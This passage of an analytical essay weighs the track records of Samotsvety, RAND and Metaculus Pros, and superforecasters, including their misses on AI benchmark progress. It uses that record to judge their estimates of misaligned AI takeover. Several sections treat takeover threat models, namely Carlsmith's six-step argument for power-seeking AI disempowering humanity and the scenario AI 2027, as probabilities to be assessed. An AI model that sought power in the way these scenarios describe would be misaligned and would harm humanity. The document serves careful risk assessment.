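### RAND's Pro Forecasters

RAND's 50 Pro Forecasters in 2024 worked on topics that RAND assigned each month, so they had less freedom to choose questions than Samotsvety's founders did. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the Pros outperformed the crowd consistently all season. Its evidence is a chart of the team's relative Brier score, which fell steadily as questions resolved, meaning that the Pros kept adding to their lead over the crowd. The score is a running total, so it has the same weakness as Samotsvety's season totals.

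I think this is decent evidence that the Pros were better than ordinary users, but not of much else. RAND selected them for past accuracy, paid them and reported the result, and it compared them with the same kind of crowd that the founders had beaten.

According to the review, the platform had 114 teams in 2024, and 43% of its forecasters belonged to one. If there were anywhere near that many in 2021, Samotsvety finished first in a much larger field than the ten teams in the earlier luck calculation, and winning twice by pure chance would be less likely. This holds only if the other teams were active, and many probably weren't.

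### Metaculus's Pro Forecasters

Metaculus has run the most careful head-to-head tests, but its Pros' opponents are AI systems. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the questions given to AI forecasting bots, which couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on those 99. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

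Metaculus scores the two teams by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 for the bots means they gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it 69% instead of 70%.

The table lists all six seasons in which the two sides have met. The scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval is estimated from his significance test.

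| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6 |

The Pros have come out ahead every time, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won theirs by larger margins, which nearly closed the gap. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

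AI has progressed faster in open contests. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and two others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Many of the honours on Samotsvety's page are high places in contests of roughly this kind. They were good results against the entrants at the time, but a first place in 2021 doesn't establish that the winner would beat a good bot today.

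These tests don't show how good the Pros are compared with other people, because the Pros' opponents are all software. But Metaculus does provide questions in common, an average per question and a margin of error, all of which are missing from Samotsvety's team results.

### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasting that uses superforecasters as its human benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and Tetlock is the institute's president, so the scorer again has a stake in superforecasters' reputation. However, the institute publishes the questions, forecasts and scoring code.

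In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public 20 questions each, drawn at random from a set of 200. About half of the set came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generated the rest from databases, for example by asking whether the number of protests in a country would rise by a given date. The public had an hour to answer, while the superforecasters had nine days and could see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through.

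The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best AI system. Foretell's scale doubles these scores, so on that scale the superforecasters' lead over the public was 0.050 per question. Sempere's average lead over the Foretell crowd in 2021 was 0.048.

The two numbers are similar but measure different things. The superforecasters' figure is for a combined forecast, usually from several people, compared with survey-takers who had three minutes per question. Sempere's is for one person compared with volunteers who had chosen to forecast, and his score shrank whenever he joined a question late. He probably had the harder test, although he could choose his questions and the superforecasters were at first assigned theirs.

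The superforecasters also did well against prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, covers the 57 market questions from that round that have since resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on these, better than the market prices' 0.100. Participants could see a slightly older market price, so the superforecasters had that to start from and improved on it. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all of them from AI systems, and only the superforecasters' and one other beat the market by enough to look convincing on their own. With that many tests, luck alone would produce about two such results. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

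Superforecasters and the best AI system are now nearly tied. The benchmark now uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. Someone who put 68.9% on the correct side of every question would score 68.9.

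AI systems quickly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, gave the best AI system a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 41% of the time.

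The superforecasters in all these comparisons are the same 39 people, who answered the questions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they were working "largely alone, with minimal updating", unlike the company's forecasters in their normal work. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an obvious interest here. The complaint about updating is fair, but the one about working alone is only partly fair, because the second half of the experiment included a discussion period. Good Judgment also argues that its forecasters beat the market on US interest rates, citing their 100% forecast of a cut in September 2025, when the market probability was in the low 90s. That difference improves the score by about 0.01 on Foretell's scale, and the company chose the example.

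The superforecasters' score on the index fell between April and August, although they made no new forecasts. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave them 80.3 on market questions, with the nearest AI system at 75.8. By August their score was 75.6, and Cassi's system was ahead on 76.6. Dominus traced the drop to the way the institute converts scores into the index, which includes the average difficulty of all market questions so far. The superforecasters' measured advantage over the market stayed the same. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace these old forecasts.

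### The Swift Centre and Sentinel

The Swift Centre and Sentinel, which both share people with Samotsvety, also rely on small panels of people who have done well in forecasting competitions. The Swift Centre is a British group that produces forecasts for other organisations. Sentinel, which Sempere co-founded, publishes regular forecasts about possible global catastrophes.

A good score for either would be welcome evidence about some of Samotsvety's members, particularly because the questions would have come from clients or current events. It would be weaker evidence about Samotsvety as a group, and it couldn't count as an independent success because some of the people are the same.

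Much of this work is also hard to score. A client may ask what would happen if a government adopted some policy, and nobody can score the answer unless the government adopts it. Sentinel's forecasts are hard to score for the same reason as Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts, because a week without a disaster gives almost no evidence of how accurate they are. Two forecasters who give a disaster a 0.1% and a 0.3% chance disagree by a factor of three, but their Brier scores differ by less than 0.00002 if it doesn't happen.

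### Is Samotsvety better than the superforecasters?

Lifland thinks so. He said in an online discussion that he was "pretty confident" of it, both in general and probably especially on AI, and gave three pieces of evidence he felt free to share. He thought the strongest was the INFER rankings, in which no superforecaster finished above the founders. The other two were public superforecasts, one on the invasion of Ukraine and one on COVID-19, that he had thought were wrong at the time.

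The INFER result is good evidence about the founders, but it covers only the superforecasters who used that platform. It is also based on season totals, which favour people who answer more questions.

In the COVID-19 forecast, which was about the Delta variant, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of daily US cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. The 14% forecast was therefore a clear miss, but cases never reached the level in the 2% forecast, which Lifland found most implausible. Lifland himself called the case weak evidence.

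The reader who objected that such examples are easy to find had been following COVID-19 closely. He said the question had seemed extremely easy, and he took that as a sign that it was unrepresentative. Lifland answered that an easy question makes the superforecasters look worse, since they still got it wrong. The reader partly conceded the point, realising that he had found the question easy because he knew the British data in detail, and that the superforecasters might have tried hard and missed it.

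The miss counts against the superforecasters, but how much depends on how many other forecasts they got right. Lifland noted that most superforecasts are private, so outsiders can't check this. He concluded that his evidence justified "some confidence but perhaps not high confidence".

A superforecaster who joined the discussion thought effort explained a lot. He said superforecasters have little incentive to research every question deeply. He placed them individually somewhere between Metaculus and an ideal group, and Samotsvety seemed to him close to that ideal. He also said Samotsvety was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment and combined its forecasts more simply, but he thought effort mattered more.

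If effort explains Samotsvety's advantage, that advantage is over superforecasters who work through a long list of questions, mostly alone. It may disappear against a dozen superforecasters working together on one question, as the Good Judgment Project's best teams did. The evidence is consistent with this. Samotsvety's founders have outscored individual superforecasters on INFER, but the only result that compares Samotsvety with combined superforecasts is from the 2023 blog contest, where it finished slightly ahead of their average on unequal terms.

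Samotsvety's membership also complicates the comparison. Eight of the sixteen people on its page are superforecasters, and Samotsvety lists one of them, Jonathan Mann, as a Pro Forecaster on INFER as well. A group that recruits superforecasters with especially good scores ought to beat the average superforecaster at least a little, even if its method were no better.

Lifland could not cite a match between the two sides with questions and scoring rules fixed in advance, and he said he would be excited to see one. Good Judgment proposed something similar in 2026, an open competition between people and AI systems with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers. A match between the two sides would have to be long. If Samotsvety were really better by 0.02 per question on Foretell's scale, and the gap varied from question to question as much as Lifland's score against the crowd did,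 the organisers would need about 370 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. Foretell and its successors scored 298 in total. The two sides would probably agree more often than Lifland and the crowd did, which would reduce the number needed, but the worse team could easily win a contest of 50 or 100 questions. The organisers would also have to decide which side Samotsvety's eight superforecasters should play for.

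## How accurate have these forecasters been about AI?

Samotsvety's public record on AI is weaker than its record on other subjects, and most of its AI record comes from Lifland. In 2022 he and nearly everyone else, including superforecasters and AI experts, badly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. In 2025 he co-wrote a scenario in which AI progressed faster than it actually did. Accurate short-term forecasters did not hold noticeably different views on existential risk from inaccurate ones.

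### Lifland's AI contests

Lifland finished 70th of 146 in Arising Intelligence 2022, a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy. He also came 15th in Forecasting AI Progress, a Metaculus tournament. These results are ordinary compared with his top ranking on INFER, although both contests tested a narrow skill.

Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament predicted numbers, such as AI systems' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) or how many papers researchers would post. Lifland thought the tournament mostly tested whether people could extend a trend and put the right amount of uncertainty around it. He believes he made a basic error in at least one round by projecting the number of AI papers without allowing for seasonal swings. He called 15th place "not great" given how few people answered each question. Metaculus questions of this kind drew between 26 and 100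 forecasters.

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up the Hypermind contest in August 2021 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). It asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool it. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

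### The MATH and MMLU misses

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The table shows what the Hypermind crowd expected and what happened.

| End of June | Crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | – |
| 2025 | 52% | – |

On one benchmark, AI reached in one year roughly the score the crowd had expected after four. The crowd forecast 57.1% on MMLU for 2022, and the result was about 68%. The crowd had considered both results very unlikely. Its forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecast, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

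Lifland's own forecast for MATH was even further off than the crowd's, and he called it "quite poor". He still finished slightly above the middle of the field, which shows how badly the others did. Hypermind limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, but he didn't think this excused his MATH forecast. He was 90% sure that even without the limit he would have given a score that high less than a 5% chance. On MMLU he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result.

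The forecasters were somewhat unlucky with timing. The 50.3% score came out on the day the forecasts were due to be settled, and the first-year forecasts would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. However, the score for 2023 suggests that the forecasts would still have looked poor the following year.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its track record and its interest in AI, and the software it used did not limit the spread of its forecast. The 50.3% score reached in 2022 was around the group's 75th percentile for 2026, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher by then. AI easily passed 50.3% by mid-2023. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result in the top quarter of their range one time in four, so this miss is less serious than the one on Hypermind.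 The forecast was still too low, and it is the closest thing available to a scored AI forecast by the group.

Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt, who is one himself, was surprised in 2021 that the crowd expected a score above 50% on MATH as early as 2025. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

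Lifland gave two main explanations. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once the language model GPT-3 had drawn attention to the field, and he hadn't given enough weight to how quickly AI systems usually improve on new language benchmarks. They had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, for example, in about a year and a half. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that the best score on another benchmark, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The second explanation is awkward for a group whose method starts from base rates, since an available base rate would have moved the forecast in the right direction.

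He then changed his forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Lifland's forecast | Before the misses | After, in mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | more than 10% | about 20% |
| Median year for transformative AI | about 2060 | about 2050 |
| Median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2047 | 2033 |

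AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Even Lifland's revised median was eight years too late. He had said that his way of turning benchmark results into longer-term forecasts felt "very brittle", because he was adjusting by how surprised he felt and had no clear model of which abilities were missing.

These forecasts are old, and AI has since moved well past the tests they covered. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 41%. By 2026, forecasters were arguing about whether AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal.

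### How well do good crowds do?

AI questions are hard even for a large and experienced crowd. Metaculus analyzed its own record on 64 yes/no questions about AI, which drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A person would get 0.207 by putting about 55% on the correct side of every question. Another Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182, equivalent to putting about 57% on the correct side.

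Metaculus published the analysis to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". It said that the claim relied on a small subset of questions, on which the community scored 0.237, and that some questions are close to a coin flip even for someone who knows the true probabilities. In its simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration. But forecasts slightly better than a coin flip still tell us little about what will happen in AI, whether or not the crowd could have done better.

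Metaculus did much better on 88 numerical questions. It scored them by treating each as a series of yes/no questions (will the number be below 10, below 11 and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The community got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the allowed range. That benchmark is easy to beat, since anyone who looks up the current value can rule out most of the range.

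The errors on numerical questions also depended on the subject. Metaculus forecast 32 benchmark scores that settled between mid-2021 and early 2023. On 15 of them, AI's progress fell in the fastest 25% of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight for a calibrated forecast. On 15 of 17 questions about the number of AI papers, researchers posted fewer than the median forecast. The biggest miss was the forecast of how much computing power a dollar would buy in a graphics chip in January 2022, which was three times too high because a shortage had pushed prices up.

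Forecasters learned from the first round of surprises. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and Metaculus's crowd made very similar ones. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the actual MATH score fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score at his 66th, both well within his range. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but still missed badly on MMLU.

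### From too slow to too fast

Lifland now works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by the end of that year. Because the scenario includes numbers for 2025, Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo could check its accuracy for that year.

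*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates a pace for each measure, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
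| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | – | behind the scenario |
| Growth in computing power | – | mostly on pace |

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped them by subject and averaged the groups, which gives between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven are about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave too much weight to one subject that matters less than what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their scenario look worse, so they can't have made it to flatter themselves.

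One of the most important measures is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph the forecasters originally published, which would make the scenario much too fast, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the forecasting model they were using, which would make the scenario almost exactly right.

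They also graded the scenario's descriptions of 2025 and judged most of them on pace, such as AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real gap at zero to two months. Descriptions are easier to get right than numerical predictions, and it is hard to know how many of these an informed reader would have doubted in early 2025.

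The AI Futures Project's forecast of how much AI would speed up research at the end of the year was too high, partly because the project had overestimated the speedup when it published the scenario. It explained that a randomised trial, which found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI coding tools, had not yet come out.

The scenario's timeline wasn't Lifland's personal median. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s as of February 2026. A scenario is also a single path without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. The grading is therefore weak evidence that Lifland overcorrected from too slow in 2022 to too fast in 2025, and better evidence about how fast AI moved in 2025 than about his accuracy.

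A yearly survey is a better test of probabilities, although it covers a larger group. In the 2025 survey, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress for the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports the results but gives no score for Samotsvety or Lifland.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
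|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

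The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. Participants overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem by about threefold, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. They could also give a range they were 80% sure of, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the true figure. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculated that the usual growth assumptions would have led to forecasts well below the true figure even with the correct starting point.

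Most of these forecasters expected AI to advance very quickly, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They still underestimated progress on several measures, so optimism about AI doesn't guarantee forecasts that are too fast. Enthusiasts who made bolder claims did worse. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year.

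The survey also gives some evidence on whether short-term accuracy indicates who is right about the long term. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Lifland launched the 2026 survey in January, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, research speed and public opinion. Nobody can score it until the year ends, but some forecasts made that month already seem to have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made her own predictions for 2026 in mid-January. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed "clearly too conservative". The typical error has therefore changed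 direction more than once since 2021, which makes it hard to correct for.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of superforecasters on AI in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which have now been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

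| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Steinhardt had noticed the same thing earlier. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and AI passed that a year early. Some of them may not have had time to account for the jump to 50.3%, which researchers announced around when the first forecasts were due.

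The experts' advantage on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields. That tendency made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

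The typical individual forecaster also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This suggests that, for AI benchmarks, a forecaster's judgment may be less useful than extrapolating from recent results.

Superforecasters may still expect AI to improve too slowly. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasters disagree widely, though. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

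The institute also checked whether people's short-term forecasting accuracy was related to their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 participants were included, a correlation would have needed to be about 0.15 to reach significance, so the institute could have missed a weak relationship. But a correlation of 0.15 would explain only about 2% of the variation in people's risk estimates.

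The check covers 38 questions, many of them on energy or weapons, and people who are good at forecasting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more informative, but there are few of them and they overlap, since the same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends scoring machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately on near-term AI questions, but treats extending those methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

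The next tournament questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

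## How much weight does the record give their AI catastrophe estimates?

Samotsvety's tournament record is a reason to give its AI estimate somewhat more weight than that of an equally informed group without one, but not a good reason to adopt the 25% figure. Superforecasters have better-documented records, and their estimates of AI catastrophe mostly run from about 0.4% to 2%, depending on the definition. Anyone who trusts forecasters for their short-term accuracy therefore needs a further reason to prefer Samotsvety's estimate to the superforecasters'.

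### The September 2022 survey

The survey grew out of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book about humanity's long-term prospects. He had expected his teammates to be sceptical about AI risk, but almost all gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070. A reader asked for the group's numbers, and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately asked for forecasts on three related questions. Eleven members answered all five questions, and Samotsvety published the results on 9 September 2022.

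| Question | All eleven | Five who were not highly engaged effective altruists before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
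| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that would change the world about as much as cheap systems able to replace all human labour. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, even if people survive.

The takeover question was "What's your probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe?" APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, a category from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Forecasters therefore had to assume that no other catastrophe would happen before such AI existed, which makes the 25% a little higher than an unconditional forecast. The group gave transformative AI an 81% chance with that assumption and AGI a 73% chance without it. If the two terms meant the same thing, these answers suggest about a 10% chance of a catastrophe coming first, and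 an unconditional chance of takeover between 22% and 23%.

The 38% is higher than the 25% because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 and covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including through misuse. Dividing 25% by the 81% for transformative AI gives a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives. Lifland made this calculation to correct a summary that had compared 25% with 38% directly. By his figures, misaligned takeover makes up about four-fifths of the total AI risk.

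To combine the forecasts, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. He converted each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplied the nine odds, took the ninth root and converted the result back into a probability. Dropping the extremes made little difference here. If they were 3% and 91.5%, including them would have raised the result from 25% to 27%. In the group's March 2022 nuclear forecast, the same choice changed the result eightfold.

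Lifland added the figures for the five to reduce concerns about in-group bias, since most of them had barely engaged with effective altruism before they joined. He seems to have dropped the highest and lowest forecasts there too, in which case the 14% is an average of only three. The published numbers also allow a rough estimate for the other six. They averaged about 42% if the five averaged 14% with nobody dropped, and between about a third and a half if the five averaged anywhere from 10% to 20%.

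The two subgroups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The five gave transformative AI an 86% chance, more than the whole group did. They disagreed about how likely takeover is once it arrives. Dividing each group's takeover estimate by its transformative AI estimate gives 16% for the five and 31% for the whole group.

The group didn't publish its reasons for any of these forecasts because the forecasters didn't have time to write them up. Lifland pointed readers to his book review, where he explained his own forecast of 35% for takeover by 2100 and wrote that he could see himself ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought.

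### Later updates

Judging by the posts listed on its site, the group has not repeated the takeover survey. As of May 2026, the newest post was from October 2024. Two posts published after the survey include forecasts about AI.

In January 2023, eight members forecast when AGI would arrive for Epoch, a research organisation that was reviewing such forecasts. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030 and an 81% chance by 2100, and put the year when the chance reaches 50% at 2041 (Samotsvety, 2023). The group described its previous forecasts as "a bit lower", which understates the change. The previous September, it had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, but in January six of the eight forecasters thought AGI more likely than not by 2039.

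Part of the change may come from a new definition of AGI, which now meant a system that could pass as a well-informed human when judges were trying hard to expose it. Such a system might exist well before AI transforms the economy. The group gave other reasons, including more time to think, hands-on use of the newest systems and less reliance on simple statistical models. These are sensible reasons to update, but they also show how unsettled the September estimates were.

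For the October 2024 post, which covered many kinds of catastrophe, Samotsvety (2024) asked seven members for the chance that each kind would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six gave a figure for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 9.7%, this time with no forecasts dropped. Six other people with the same spread of opinion could easily have produced a pooled estimate of 5% or 18%.

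The new figure doesn't show whether the group had become more or less worried about takeover, because the question covered only ten years and left out any takeover that killed fewer than a million people a year. At least one forecaster also counted wars fought with AI. That forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which comes to 40% overall. Another said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested polling themselves and averaging the answers. On the EA Forum copy, *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, someone who appears to be from the group replied that the exercise was "pretty casual" and that it would be easy to imagine putting in ten or a hundred times more effort.

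### From the wins to the estimate

The tournament wins support the 25% estimate only if they reflect skill, the eleven people surveyed share that skill, and it carries over from forecasts months ahead to forecasts decades ahead, and to an event that has never happened.

The wins probably reflect some skill, but the founders were only three of the survey's eleven respondents, and at most three of the nine whose forecasts counted after Lifland dropped the extremes. The others' individual records suggest that the typical respondent was also a good short-term forecaster, but nobody has scored the eleven together on a shared set of questions.

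Applying this record to a 78-year question is harder to defend. Samotsvety warned readers in January 2023 that the record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that settled within 12 months.

Evidence on forecasts over decades is scarce but not all discouraging. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, describes the nuclear result as surprising, because earlier research had found that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls over longer time spans. The specialists could tell likely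 from unlikely cases as far as 25 years ahead.

This result helps Samotsvety less than it might seem. The study covered subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly. The people who did well were also subject specialists, while Samotsvety's members are mostly generalists, though about five had some AI expertise at the time of the survey.

PredictionBook, where amateurs record and judge their own predictions, had 47,548 usable forecasts, but only 1,369 were for more than five years ahead. On forecasts of more than a year, events happened less often than people expected, even among the most active users. Metaculus's community forecast was well calibrated within a year of a question settling, but further out it also tended to overestimate how often things would happen. Fitting a straight line to PredictionBook's longest-range forecasts gives a correction that would turn 25% into about 11%. The correction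 is crude, since it turns any forecast below 13% into a negative number. But if Samotsvety's members share the usual bias on long-range questions, their estimate is too high.

An AI takeover has no base rate, so forecasters have to judge an argument instead. Carlsmith's report, which most of the group had at least read, breaks that argument into six claims, each assuming the ones before it are true. In 2023, Good Judgment had superforecasters review the report and give their own probabilities.

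| Claim | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong reasons to use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| The damage grows until humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5% |
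| Losing power this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three claims, which are closest to ordinary technology forecasting. Nearly all the disagreement is about the last three, on which nobody has ever been scored. The superforecasters' own numbers also don't fit together well, since their six probabilities multiply to 0.2% but their combined answer for the whole argument was 1%.

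To bear on estimates of AI takeover, tournament accuracy would have to carry over from the founders' team to the larger group, from months to decades, and from familiar events to unprecedented ones. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation in accuracy from one year to the next was 0.65. Even if we generously assume the same correlation at each of these three steps, and the losses are independent, the overall correlation would be 0.65³, or about 0.27. By this rough calculation, tournament accuracy would explain less than a tenth of the differences in how well people judge the chance of takeover. The link was even weaker in the only direct test, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with participants' views on long-term risk.

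### Reasons to give it more weight

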